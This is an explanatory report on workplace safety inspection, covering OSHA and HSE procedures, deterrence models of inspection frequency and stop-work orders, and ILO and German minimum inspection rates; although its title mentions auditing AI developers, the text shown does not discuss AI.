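# Inspection Frequency and Stop-Work Powers in Safety Regulation, and Their Use for Auditing AI Developers

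## What safety inspectors do and what they can order

Safety inspectors are public officials who visit workplaces, check whether they comply with the law, and order changes where they do not. The main international standard for their work is the Labour Inspection Convention of 1947, a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. The ILO's *Guidelines on general principles of labour inspection* (2022) reprint the treaty and explain how to apply it. States that ratify the treaty must inspect workplaces "as often and as thoroughly as is necessary" to make the law effective, and must enable inspectors to obtain immediate measures when workers are in imminent danger. The strongest such measure is a stoppage order, which can halt work, close an area, shut down equipment or stop the supply of a product until the danger or violation is fixed.

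Frequent inspections are expensive mainly for the regulator, and stop-work orders mainly for the company. It is surprisingly hard to establish how many injuries each prevents, partly because of how inspections work.

### One inspection from start to finish

An imaginary woodworking factory in the United States has about 320 workers and a table saw with its guard removed. Its regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has jurisdiction over roughly 7 million worksites and can visit only a fraction of them. A 2016 OSHA fact sheet ranks the reasons for a visit, from highest priority to lowest: imminent danger, severe injuries, workers' complaints, referrals from other bodies, targeted inspections of dangerous industries or of workplaces with high injury rates, and follow-up visits. For a minor complaint, OSHA may only telephone the employer and ask for a written reply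 within five working days. OSHA visits the woodworking factory because it has a high injury rate.

The officer first reads the factory's inspection history and then arrives unannounced during working hours. US law generally forbids advance notice because, as OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* explains, employers can quickly alter or disguise many of the conditions the law covers. In the narrow exceptions, notice normally comes no more than 24 hours ahead. The employer can refuse entry without a warrant, in which case the officer leaves and the agency decides whether to go to court. British inspectors have a right to enter any workplace without notice, according to Tameside Council's *What to expect when a Health and Safety inspector calls*.

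Once inside, the officer holds a short opening meeting with management and, if there is one, a workers' representative. The officer then asks for the factory's injury logs for the past three years. From these comes the DART rate, which counts injuries and illnesses serious enough to cause days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job:

DART rate = (number of cases ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000

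The figure 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time workers work in a year. In OSHA's example, 22 cases over 645,089 hours give a rate of 6.8, or about seven cases a year for every 100 workers. The officer takes the cases from a log that the employer keeps.

A manager and a workers' representative then accompany the officer on the walk-round. A comprehensive inspection covers substantially all the hazardous areas of a plant, while a complaint about one machine normally leads to an inspection of that machine alone, unless the officer finds signs of wider problems. At the saw, the officer photographs the blade and interviews workers in private, even if the employer objects. The chapter on case files in OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* uses this situation as an example. The officer asks who took the guard off, whether the employer knew, how long people had been using the saw without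 it, and whether there was a rule against doing so that anyone enforced. If the manager refits the guard on the spot, the officer must still record the violation, though a quick repair can reduce the penalty.

After a closing meeting, the officer reports to the area director, who decides on the citation. The citation describes the violation, usually proposes a penalty and sets a date for the repair. OSHA must issue the citation within six months of the violation. The repair date should be the earliest the employer can reasonably meet, normally within 30 days for a simple safety fault such as a missing guard. The employer must post a copy of the citation at or near the saw.

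The employer then has 15 working days to accept or contest the citation. According to OSHA's booklet for employers (2024), contesting it in good faith suspends both the duty to repair and the duty to pay until an independent commission rules. An employer who contests the whole citation can therefore leave the guard off until the case ends without missing the repair deadline.

If this employer accepts, it must certify in writing within ten days of the repair date that the guard is back. For the most serious violations, it must also send proof, such as a photograph or a repair bill. OSHA does not normally return to check the saw if the employer or the workers supply evidence of the repair, according to the chapter on repairs in its *Field Operations Manual*. If an officer does return and finds the blade still unguarded, OSHA can propose a further penalty for each day the violation continues.

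### The ladder of responses

A citation with a fine is one of several responses, which can be roughly ranked from mild to severe. Their names and details differ between countries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes its responses in its *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015) and *Types of notice*.

The mildest measure is advice, spoken or written. An improvement notice is stronger and orders an employer to put right a breach of the law by a set date. In Britain that date should be at least 21 days away, and an appeal suspends the notice. A fine is the next most severe measure. An American inspectorate can propose one itself, whereas in Britain a court imposes it after a conviction. A stoppage order, called a prohibition notice in Britain, ranks above a fine. It requires a risk of serious injury, but not a breach of any rule. Prosecution is the most severe measure, and ignoring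 an improvement or prohibition notice is itself a crime.

Inspectors can skip milder enforcement measures, and they can use two measures at once. HSE gives the example of an unguarded power press, a machine that stamps metal. The inspector may serve a prohibition notice to stop the press that day, and an improvement notice for the poor maintenance that let the guard go missing.

A stoppage order differs from a fine in purpose, timing and cost. The ILO notes that the two can run in parallel because a fine punishes a violation, whereas an order removes a danger. A fine arrives weeks or months after the visit, or later if there is an appeal. A stoppage order usually takes effect at once, and the ILO advises against letting an appeal suspend it, because workers would then face the danger until the appeal was decided. British inspectors can postpone an order's effect when a sudden stop would itself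 be dangerous, for instance in the middle of a chemical process.

A stoppage order costs the owner lost production, and the regulator does not set the amount. If a press earns $20,000 a day and the owner needs five days to find and fit a guard, the order costs $100,000. If a fitter has a guard in stock, the cost may be only a few thousand. The order therefore gives the owner a strong reason to hurry, whereas a fixed fine of $10,000 would be the same in both cases. But the cost of the order depends on how busy the machine is and has little to do with how badly the owner behaved. Stopping a spare press costs almost nothing, while mistakenly stopping the only press in the plant may cost a great deal, and a successful appeal months later does not recover the lost output. The ILO therefore wants a rapid appeal wherever a notice halts production, and a clear statement of what the employer has to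 do to restart.

### Three measures of how much inspection there is

When people say that a country has "more inspection" than another, they may mean any of three things. The inspector ratio is the number of inspectors relative to the number of workers they cover, such as one per 10,000. The inspection rate is the share of regulated sites that inspectors visit in a year, or the number of inspections each site receives in a year. The third measure is time, the hours that inspectors spend on site, either per visit or in total. A simple identity connects them:

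inspection rate = (inspectors × yearly site hours per inspector) ÷ (hours per inspection × number of sites)

A hypothetical region shows how they can diverge. It has 1,000 factories with 100 workers each, and no factory gets more than one visit a year. The government hires two more inspectors but also adds paperwork that cuts each inspector's time on site from 800 hours a year to 600. The chief inspector can then choose between short and long visits.

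| | Before | After, with short visits | After, with long visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Inspector ratio | 1 per 10,000 workers | 1 per 8,333 | 1 per 8,333 |
| Total hours on site | 8,000 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Hours per inspection | 20 | 12 | 24 |
| Inspections | 400 | 600 | 300 |
| Inspection rate | 40% | 60% | 30% |

The ratio improves under both plans. Short visits also raise the inspection rate by half, but inspectors spend much less time at each factory. Long visits make each inspection more thorough, but inspectors reach a quarter fewer factories. A minister could truthfully announce an improvement under either plan, even though inspectors spend less total time in factories than they did before the hiring.

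The 1947 Convention requires inspectorates to publish figures on their staff, the workplaces and workers they cover, and their visits, but not on hours spent on site. These figures are enough to calculate the ratio of inspectors to workers and an approximate rate of inspection. But an inspection of one saw and an inspection of a whole plant may each count as one visit, so official statistics can hide large differences in what inspections cover.

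### Two ways in which inspection can change behaviour

Inspections can change a company's behaviour before or after they happen. The threat effect, which economists and criminologists also call general deterrence, is the change caused by the prospect of an inspection or penalty, as when a furniture maker hears about the woodworking factory's fine and checks its own saws. The corrective effect, or specific deterrence, is the change at a site after an inspection or penalty there, as when the woodworking factory refits its guard because of the citation.

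The threat effect depends on firms hearing about enforcement, and regulators help spread the news. HSE lists its notices and prosecutions on a public website and considers publicising convictions that might deter others. The two effects overlap at the inspected site. The owner repairs the saw because of the order, but may also maintain other machines better for fear of a second visit, since in the United States a similar violation within five years can count as a repeated one.

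A corrective effect reaches only the sites that inspectors visit, so it grows with the number of visits and probably with their quality. A threat effect can reach every site whose managers believe a visit is possible, including the great majority that see no inspector in a given year. This effect is also much harder to detect. If fear of inspection makes all factories equally careful, comparing inspected and uninspected factories will show no difference, even if that fear has prevented many injuries.

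### Why the effects are hard to measure

Simply comparing injuries at inspected and uninspected sites would make inspections look misleadingly harmful, because regulators sensibly send their scarce inspectors to sites that are already more dangerous than others. OSHA gives priority to places where someone has just died or lost a limb, and HSE takes death, injury and ill-health rates into account when it plans its visits.

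Comparing each site with its own past runs into another problem, regression to the mean. Injuries are partly a matter of luck, and in a plant with 50 full-time workers, a single extra case raises the DART rate by two points. Suppose 1,000 factories are all equally safe and average four injuries a year each. In a given year, about 50 of them will have eight or more by chance, and those 50 will average between eight and nine. If the regulator inspects exactly these factories, their average will drop back to about four the next year, even if the inspections have no effect. Real factories differ in their underlying danger, so the automatic fall is smaller than in this example. It is still large enough to be mistaken for an effect of the inspections, and a study without a comparable group of uninspected high-injury sites cannot separate the two.

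Injury records can also be unreliable. Employers write the logs, and some under-report, either through carelessness or because a bad record attracts inspectors. OSHA warns its officers about company policies that discourage workers from reporting injuries, and some of these policies may be illegal. An inspection can change how many injuries are recorded as well as how many occur, because officers check the logs and can follow up on gaps. Suppose a plant has ten injuries in a year and logs six, then has eight the year after a visit and logs seven. Actual injuries have fallen by a fifth, but the official figure has risen by about 17 per cent. A nervous manager may instead hide more injuries after a visit, which would make the inspection look more effective than it was. Deaths are much harder to hide, but they are so rare at any one site that a study needs a very large number of sites to detect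 a change.

Researchers can use three broad kinds of evidence to get around these problems. Randomised experiments choose by lottery which sites to inspect, so selection and regression to the mean affect both groups alike. They can give a clean estimate of the corrective effect, but usually miss the threat effect, because the sites that are not inspected also know about the regulator. They are also poorly suited to studying stoppage orders, because regulators are unlikely to decide at random whether to leave a lethal machine running. Observational studies use ordinary records from many sites over many years and can look for threat effects, for example among the neighbours of a company that has just paid a fine. Their results depend on the assumption that the sites they compare would otherwise have fared alike. Case evidence, especially from disaster inquiries, can provide detail on what inspectors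 saw, what they ordered and why they held back. It comes almost entirely from places where something went badly wrong, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how often the same practices worked.

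## What deterrence theory predicts about frequency and stoppage

The economic theory of deterrence assumes that a firm decides whether to break a safety rule by comparing what it would save, for example by leaving the guard off a machine, with what it could lose if an inspector found out. Few managers do this calculation on paper, but the theory gives fairly definite predictions about how often inspectors need to visit and how much the power to stop work adds to deterrence.

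### When it pays to comply

The modern theory starts with Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, extended the idea to regulatory agencies and gave the simplest version of the arithmetic: a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine amounts to an expected punishment of $100. A firm that cares only about money will therefore comply if

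c < p × F

where c is the yearly cost of complying, p is the probability that inspectors detect the violation during the year, and F is the fine. A stoppage order adds the value of the lost production, L. Inspectors do not stop work every time they find a violation, so L counts only with the probability s that they use the power:

c < p × (F + s × L)

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that keeping the guard on a press costs $6,000 a year in maintenance and slower work. Inspectors have a 5% chance of finding the guard missing, and the fine is $10,000. The press earns $20,000 a day and a stoppage would last ten days, so L is $200,000.

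| What happens on detection | Expected yearly loss from leaving the guard off | Detection probability above which complying pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $500 | 60% |
| Fine, plus a stoppage in one case out of four | $3,000 | 10% |
| Fine, plus a stoppage every time | $10,500 | 2.9% |

The fine is negligible next to the $6,000 cost of the guard, and hardly any inspectorate could raise its detection rate to 60%. If detection always leads to a stoppage, the guard is worthwhile, even though a stoppage would happen only once in 20 years on average. If inspectors have the power but rarely use it, as in the middle row, the owner is better off taking the risk. Stoppages also fail to deter if detection is rare enough. At a 1% chance of detection, even the bottom row comes to only $2,100.

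This suggests an obvious way to save money. If firms respond only to the product of probability and penalty, the state can halve the number of inspections, double the penalty and lose nothing. Becker followed this logic to its end, where the probability is close to zero and the penalty is enormous, and gave reasons why it might fail. One is attitude to risk. He wrote the value of an offence to the offender as

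p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence, f is the penalty and U is the satisfaction that the offender gets from a given amount of money. Only for someone indifferent to risk does this come down to the gain minus the expected penalty, Y − p × f. Becker cited early studies in which criminals responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his framework means that they like taking risks. Rare and heavy penalties work poorly on such people. It is not obvious that factory owners resemble burglars, though. An owner with a lifetime's savings in one plant may well dread a shutdown more than its expected cost would justify, and researchers have since compared fines with inspections directly in US mines.

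Severe penalties have other problems. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think the punishment is excessive. Stigler pointed out that if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Similarly, a plant that expects a ten-day shutdown for a missing warning sign has little reason to avoid worse violations. Block and Sidak, in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, argued that because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake legitimate business conduct for price fixing, exorbitant penalties with a tiny chance of enforcement are not the best policy. The same argument applies to shutdowns, because inspectors also make mistakes.

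### How long a hazard has to last before inspectors find it

The probability p depends on how often inspectors come and on how long the hazard lasts. Suppose they visit every T days, and a hazard appears at a random point between visits and lasts D days. The chance that a visit falls within those days is

min(1, D/T)

Now suppose that visits come at random, at an average rate of r per day, and are equally likely on any day whatever happened before. The chance of no visit in D days is then exp(−rD), so the chance of at least one is

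1 − exp(−rD)

| Length of hazard | One visit a year, fixed | One a year, random | Four a year, fixed | Four a year, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 30 days | 8% | 8% | 33% | 28% |
| 180 days | 49% | 39% | 100% | 86% |

Going from one visit a year to four greatly raises the chance of catching a hazard that lasts 30 days. The chance stays close to zero for a hazard that lasts a day, such as an unsupported trench that workers dig in the morning and fill in the evening. Inspectors would need to come every other day to have an even chance of seeing that trench. For short-lived hazards, a regulator has to rely on workers' reports or on the deterrent effect of penalties for the few cases it catches.

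Fixed visits do slightly better in the table because random ones sometimes bunch together, and a second visit to the same hazard detects nothing new. The gap is wider for a hazard that never goes away by itself. Such a hazard lasts an average of six months before an inspector arrives if there is one fixed visit a year, and an average of a year if visits are random at the same rate.

Both formulas also assume that an inspector on site always notices the hazard. If inspectors notice it on only half of their visits, the chance of finding a short-lived hazard falls by about half. An agency therefore gains nothing by doubling its visits if each one becomes so hurried that inspectors notice only half as many of the hazards present.

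### Visits that firms can see coming

The case for fixed visits assumes that hazards arise independently of the visit schedule. A manager who knows the dates can take a machine's guard off the day after one visit and put it back the day before the next, so the chance of detection is zero whatever the value of D/T. If visits are random and unannounced, leaving the guard off for 30 days carries the same 28% risk of detection whenever the 30 days begin. Random visits can therefore deter better, even though they find fewer of the hazards that nobody is trying to hide.

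Most real inspection programmes fall between fully predictable and fully random. Inspectors arrive without notice, but firms can roughly predict when they will come because the rules require regular visits. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, studied this in American nursing homes, which state agencies must inspect at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. About three-quarters of inspections took place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. They used payroll records and patient assessments to measure each home's weekly effort on care. Effort was low when an inspection was unlikely and rose as the next one approached. Residents were more likely to die in the low-effort weeks, and changes in the mix of patients did not explain the pattern.

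Nursing homes' effort responded strongly to a small risk of inspection and then levelled off, so a modest risk all year should produce more effort than a high risk concentrated in a few months. Using a model fitted to these data, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that making inspections unpredictable, without adding visits, would save as many additional lives as 10% more inspections. However, some homes would go a long time between visits, and in an average week regulators would have about 3% less information about the quality of care. These estimates come from simulations of one industry, but the researchers found similarly regular visits in US mines and in food and drug factories, so managers there have had the same opportunity to relax after an inspection.

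A theoretical result in Ball and Knoepfle's *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* supports random timing for safety inspections. The paper finds that random inspections are best when effort mainly prevents breakdowns, and predictable ones are best when effort mainly brings about successes, as in a research project.

### Why firms comply when fines are low

Inspections are often rare and fines low, so the compliance condition implies widespread violations, yet many firms comply. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers an influential explanation. In its model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It inspects firms in the good group rarely and fines them lightly. If it catches one in violation, it moves that firm to the bad group, where inspections are frequent and fines heavy. The firm can return to the good group only after an inspection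 finds it in compliance, and even then the regulator may keep it in the bad group.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model. In each period, a firm in the good group has a 20% chance of being inspected and is fined $50 if inspectors find a violation. In the bad group, the chance is 50% and the fine is $300. Complying costs $200 a period. Even in the bad group the expected fine is $150, so a firm that considered only one period at a time would break the rules in both groups.

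A firm that looks further ahead also considers the benefit of leaving the bad group. Suppose inspectors release 90% of the firms they find complying in the bad group, and the firm values a cost one period later at 90% of the same cost now. A firm in the bad group that never complies will pay fines with a present value of $1,500. If it complies until its release and then violates in the good group, its total expected cost is about $877. The prospect of less inspection therefore leads the firm to comply when the fine alone would not, but only if release is likely. When inspectors release just 10% of compliant firms, complying costs about $1,737, so the firm does better to keep violating and pay the fines.

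In this model, the firm complies only while it is in the bad group, which is about 31% of the time, and the firms with a good record are the ones cheating. But the scheme still achieves some compliance with only about 29 inspections per 100 firms in each period. If the regulator spread these inspections evenly and fined every violator it caught $300, the expected fine would be $88, and no firm with compliance costs of $200 would comply.

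When 114 students at Purdue University played the game for small sums, Cason and Gangadharan found compliance of 63% in the bad group and 11% in the good one. Harrington's model predicts 100% and zero, so the groups differed in the predicted direction, but by much less. Raymond (1999) showed that the model's results need not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. There are also other explanations for high compliance. In *regulatory dealing*, an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better behaviour elsewhere. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) point to research outside economics on social norms and company culture. If most managers obey the law because it is the law, the condition at the start of this section describes only a minority of firms.

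### Escalating responses

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) starts from the mixed motives of the people being regulated. Braithwaite had interviewed and observed managers in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes, and found that some cared only about profit, some cared about doing the right thing, and many did both at different times. Relying on persuasion alone invites the managers who care only about profit to exploit the regulator, while punishing everybody insults those who want to do the right thing and teaches the industry to resist. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes at every opportunity will also spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

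Their solution is tit for tat, a strategy from game theory. The inspector begins by cooperating, gets tough if the firm cheats, and forgives it once it reforms. The regulator's responses form a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then shuts the plant or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence. Escalation can include more frequent inspections, much as it does for firms in Harrington's bad group. It also deals with firms that drag out negotiations because delay is cheaper than compliance.

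On this view, a regulator whose only sanction is a shutdown is in a weak position. Firms know it cannot close a plant over a minor fault without a public outcry, so the threat is not credible. In the compliance condition, L is huge but s is close to zero. Milder sanctions give the inspector a first response to minor faults, and each one the firm ignores makes the next more defensible. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argue that regulators can "speak more softly" when firms know the regulator can escalate to severe sanctions. They drew on a survey of 96 Australian agencies, including some that could take over banks or halt production on oil rigs and almost never did. The survey did not measure whether those agencies achieved their goals, and an agency may never use its strongest power because firms already fear it or because its industry has captured it.

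The strategy depends on repeated dealings, so a firm that expects to meet the inspector only once can cheat safely. Some owners are also too stubborn or irrational to respond to fines, and the two authors accept that the law then needs measures that physically prevent the harm. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that tough enforcement produces the intended reaction only where the regulator can bring the law into line with what firms consider right.

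Stoppage orders are also hard to place on the enforcement pyramid because they serve two purposes. A shutdown used as punishment belongs near the top, after milder steps have failed, but one used to protect against immediate danger has to be available on the first visit, even if the firm is cooperative. A regulator that treats every stoppage as a sign of failed cooperation will hesitate to issue one to a firm it likes.

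### Minimum rates or targeting

When inspectors are limited in number, each visit to a safe workplace means one fewer to a dangerous one, which is the case for targeting inspections. Stigler wanted agencies to minimise the sum of the damage from violations and the cost of enforcement, which means pursuing frequent and harmful violators rather than the many easy cases that look good in an annual report.

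Imagine a region with 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk factories, and enough inspectors for 200 visits a year. A visit prevents 0.5 injuries at a high-risk factory and 0.05 at a low-risk one. If every visit goes to a high-risk factory, the inspectorate prevents 100 injuries a year. If it visits all the factories in rotation, once every five years, it prevents 28 a year. Differences like this are why simulations of better targeting can show large gains.

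But these figures include only the corrective effect. Under pure targeting, the 800 low-risk factories know they won't be inspected, so p is zero and no fine or stoppage can deter them, however large. If the law instead required inspectors to visit 10% of the low-risk factories each year, chosen by lottery, 80 visits would move away from the high-risk group and the number of injuries prevented directly would fall from 100 to 64. The requirement would still be worth having if the possibility of a visit prevented more than 36 injuries a year across the low-risk group, or 4.5 per 100 factories, ignoring any loss of deterrence at the high-risk sites. The theory doesn't predict whether the effect is that large, so it has to be measured.

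Two more arguments support a minimum inspection frequency. A targeting formula can be wrong, and an agency that never visits the sites it considers safe will not discover the error. A formula that relies on employers' own injury logs also rewards under-reporting.

The other argument for a minimum inspection requirement is political. Stigler observed that legislators who dislike a law find it much easier to cut the enforcement budget than to repeal the statute. He thought this flexibility desirable, but someone who wants the law enforced will see it as a danger. Ayres and Braithwaite report that US enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27% of their 1977 peak by 1982, and were 30% above that peak by 1984. OSHA also suffered severe staff cuts under the Reagan administration. A minimum requirement does not provide inspectors, but if a budget cut leaves the agency unable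 to meet it, the agency visibly breaches a legal duty. A cut can still be made less visible if the agency keeps up the number of visits but shortens them.

The deterrent effect of a legal minimum for inspections depends heavily on its wording. A duty to inspect each site every 12 months creates the predictable schedule that nursing homes exploit. A duty to inspect a set share of sites, drawn at random, means every site is always at some risk of a visit, though chance will leave some unvisited for years. Targeting can also be designed to deter. Choosing sites by past violations, as in Harrington's model, lets a firm earn fewer visits by complying, whereas a firm can do little to change its risk of a visit if inspectors choose by industry or size.

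### When to stop the work

Stopping dangerous work is a decision under uncertainty, and the basic rule is to stop when

q × H > C

where q is the probability that the harm happens if work goes on, H is the size of the harm in money, and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose the unguarded press has a 1% chance each day of taking off someone's hand, and that society values preventing this at $4 million. The expected harm is $40,000 a day. Stopping the press costs $20,000 a day, so the inspector should stop it. The break-even point is a daily risk of 0.5%. The length of the repair makes no difference here, because the expected harm and the lost production both grow with each day that the owner waits for a new guard.

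Inspectors can also err by stopping a safe press, which wastes production and weakens deterrence. If they stop the presses of compliant owners with a probability of e a year, complying only lowers the risk of a stoppage from p to e. In the earlier example, with a stoppage after every detection, an e of 3% would cut the owner's gain from complying from $10,500 to $4,500, which is less than the guard costs. Stigler worried that agencies may impose too many costs on firms because they do not pay those costs themselves.

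Individual inspectors may have the opposite incentive. If the new guard takes five days to arrive and the daily risk of an accident is 1%, the chance of an accident in that time is about 5%. The inspector is right to stop the press, even though about 95 times out of 100 no accident would have happened. The owner can show $100,000 of lost production, but nobody can show that the order prevented an injury. If superiors judge stoppages by hindsight, nearly every correct one will look like a false alarm.

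An inspector who expects, say, one unit of blame for a stoppage that seems unnecessary and ten for an accident after letting work continue will stop the press only if the chance of an accident during the five days is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The rule above puts the threshold at 2.5%, so the inspector will leave machines with risks between the two thresholds running, including this press, when the rule would stop them. The inspector's threshold can drop abruptly after a well-publicised disaster, when the blame for missing a danger grows.

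Owners can learn how reluctant their inspectors are to stop work. If they come to expect a stoppage in only one case in four, the expected loss from leaving the guard off falls to $3,000 a year, and spending $6,000 to keep the guard in place no longer pays.

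## What official records show about minimum inspection rates

Lawmakers and international bodies have tried to guarantee a minimum amount of inspection in three ways. The ILO proposed a ratio of inspectors to workers, Germany requires its states to inspect a share of workplaces each year, and since 1977 US law has required a fixed number of visits to every mine. Official records are fairly good evidence of how far inspectorates meet these minimums, but much weaker evidence of whether the minimums prevent injuries.

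### Where "one inspector per 10,000 workers" came from

Article 16 of the ILO's *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* requires inspections as often as necessary but sets no minimum frequency, and Article 10 requires only a "sufficient number" of inspectors. Governments are supposed to base that number on the size and type of their workplaces, the number of workers, the complexity of the law, the resources available and the practical conditions of visits. A country with one inspector for every million workers would struggle to defend its staffing under these articles, but neither sets a specific threshold for a breach.

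The well-known ratios come from the ILO's *Strategies and practice for labour inspection* (2006), a paper for its Governing Body. The paper called them "reasonable benchmarks" that countries should approach.

| Type of economy | Benchmark | Inspectors per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial market economies | 1 per 10,000 workers | 1.00 |
| Industrialising economies | 1 per 15,000 | 0.67 |
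| Transition economies (moving from central planning to markets) | 1 per 20,000 | 0.50 |
| Less developed countries | 1 per 40,000 | 0.25 |

The paper gave no calculation or injury data to support these numbers. It said that the ILO already used them when advising governments, and that inspectors per worker was the only indicator that allowed international comparison at the time. It also acknowledged that no single measure was enough. The benchmark is lowest for the poorest countries, and there is no obvious reason to think that work is safer there, so the ratios probably reflect what governments could afford more than what workers needed. Many countries still fell short. ETUI-REHS's *ILO advocates an ambitious programme to strengthen labour inspection worldwide* (2006), a news item from the research institute of Europe's trade unions, reported that Bangladesh had one inspector for every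 3.2 million workers. That is 80 times as many workers per inspector as the lowest benchmark allows.

The ILO has since dropped this approach. Its 2022 guidelines advise that a ratio based only on the number of workers "should not be used as a benchmark", because it leaves out most of the factors in Article 10. For example, a ratio of one inspector per 10,000 workers would provide one inspector for a steelworks with 10,000 workers and one for 2,000 shops with five workers each. The first could inspect the steelworks thoroughly, but the second would need years to visit all the shops. Inspectors' duties also differ between countries. Many inspectors enforce rules on wages, child labour and illegal employment as well as safety. If they spend a quarter of their time on safety, a ratio of one per 10,000 workers is effectively one per 40,000 for safety. The ILO also warns that where governments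 do not pay inspectors' travel costs, inspectors hardly ever visit some workplaces.

### Which countries meet the ratios

People still use the ratios, partly because the data are easy to find. The OECD's *Labour law enforcement* (2026), part of a review of Colombia by an organisation of mostly rich countries, puts the average across 32 countries at 0.79 inspectors per 10,000 workers, using the latest figures for each. This is about a fifth below the benchmark for industrial market economies. The average is not weighted by country size, and some members are well above it. According to DBnomics' *Inspectors per 10'000 employed persons*, a February 2024 copy of the ILO's data series, Armenia has had between 1.06 and 1.14, which would meet even the benchmark for industrial market economies. Argentina has never had more than 0.41 in the years on record, well below the benchmark of 0.67 for industrialising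 economies.

Colombia had 1,130 inspectors in 2025, or roughly 0.45 per 10,000 workers. It has 129 vacancies, and a decree allows it to hire another 460 people. If it filled all 589 posts, it would have 0.68 inspectors per 10,000 workers, just above the benchmark for industrialising economies.

But other measures of inspection in Colombia conflict. Its inspectors made 15,952 visits in 2025, or 14 each, which is less than a fifth of the OECD average and the lowest in the ranking. The ILO, however, counts only about 12,400 Colombian workplaces as liable to inspection, because it relies on administrative registers and much of the economy is informal. Dividing the visits by that number gives an inspection rate of 129%. So on paper, Colombia has too few inspectors and they make unusually few visits, yet those visits are enough to inspect every workplace more than once a year. Inspectors also opened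 fewer penalty procedures in 2025 (510) than in 2017 (3,177), even though visits in response to complaints more than tripled between 2020 and 2025.

Kathayat et al. looked for a relationship between inspector ratios and safety in 85 "ILO regions", including Malaysia and Saskatchewan, Canada. They plotted trends in yearly official data and ran more than 20 regressions. They used the results to suggest preliminary baselines, apparently in inspectors per 10,000 workers: 0.87 to 1.5 for their first group of regions, 0.44 to 1.5 for the second, 0.49 to 1.5 for the third and fourth, and 0.75 to 1.5 for Malaysia. Saskatchewan's ratio has been steady at 1.0 to 1.5 for some years, so they advise the province to look at other influences on safety, such as workplace culture.

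These baselines are weak evidence for any particular ratio. The study is ecological, meaning it compares whole regions rather than individual workplaces. Regions with many inspectors also tend to be richer, with fewer people in dangerous jobs and better medical care, any of which could explain a lower death rate. Governments may also hire inspectors because injuries are high, and more inspectors can mean fuller injury records. In 20 regressions at the usual 95% confidence level, one would on average look significant by chance alone. Even at face value, a range such as 0.44 to 1.5 is too wide to guide hiring, since the top is more than three times the bottom.

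### Three kinds of minimum

The three designs lead to very different amounts of inspection. In a hypothetical country with 2 million workers in 100,000 workplaces, an inspection takes ten hours and each inspector has 1,500 hours a year for inspections.

| Rule | Inspectors needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector per 10,000 workers | 200 | Not specified, at most 30,000 |
| 5% of workplaces a year | 33 | 5,000 |
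| Two visits a year to each workplace | 1,333 | 200,000 |

A staffing ratio requires the government to hire inspectors but not to inspect any workplace. A 5% share requires a number of visits, but 95% of workplaces may go uninspected in any one year. A fixed number of visits per site covers every workplace but costs 40 times as much as the 5% rule, so it is affordable mainly for small and dangerous industries. The United States had about 12,000 mines that required regular inspections when auditors last looked closely, and American law on food and drug factories sets much longer intervals between visits.

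Most other American workplaces have no minimum inspection rate. The ILO counted 2,100 labour inspectors in the United States in the mid-2000s. In the early 2020s, OSHA and its state partner agencies had about 1,850 inspectors for some 130 million workers, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of inspector. That is about one inspector for every 70,000 workers, or a seventh of the ILO's benchmark for rich countries. If each inspector did 40 inspections a year, they would reach about 1% of OSHA's roughly 7 million worksites annually, and an average site would wait about 95 years for an inspection. In practice, the wait is much shorter for a foundry with a bad injury record, while an insurance office may never be inspected.

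### What counts towards the German 5%

In Germany the federal parliament makes workplace safety law and the 16 states enforce it. A reform that took effect in 2021 gave the states five years to increase their inspections, and since January 2026 each state has had to inspect at least 5% of its establishments every calendar year. The law did not define an inspection. The Bundesregierung's *Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zur Mindestbesichtigungsquote* (2023), an administrative rule from the federal government, filled the gap with a formula:

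inspection rate = (inspections with system assessment ÷ establishments in the previous year's official statistics) × 100

In an inspection with system assessment, the inspector checks how the employer organises safety, in seven steps that include who is responsible for what, how workers are trained and what happens in an emergency. Six further steps cover the employer's risk assessment, and the inspector then compares a sample of the paperwork with what people are doing on site. In establishments with fewer than 20 employees, the inspector can skip the part on organisation if the employer has arranged for a safety specialist and a company doctor.

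Much of an inspectorate's ordinary work therefore does not count toward the minimum rate. The rule excludes visits to building sites, visits in connection with permits, desk work, and repeat visits to the same establishment in the same year. The Bundesregierung's *Mindestbesichtigungsquote und Personalentwicklung der Arbeitsschutzverwaltungen* (2025) explains that visits by the German accident insurers' own inspectors count only if a state has formally delegated the task to them.

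Figures from the Senatspressestelle Bremen (2020), the press office of the city-state's government, show that the inspection rate depends heavily on which inspections are counted. Bremen's inspectors carried out 1,090 safety inspections in 2019. Only 198 of them, or 18%, were system inspections, which took three days on average, including preparation and follow-up. Under the federal rule, Bremen's rate would be less than a fifth of what a simple count of inspections suggests. Between 2018 and 2019, the total fell by 12% while system inspections rose by 23%, so the direction of the trend also depends on the definition.

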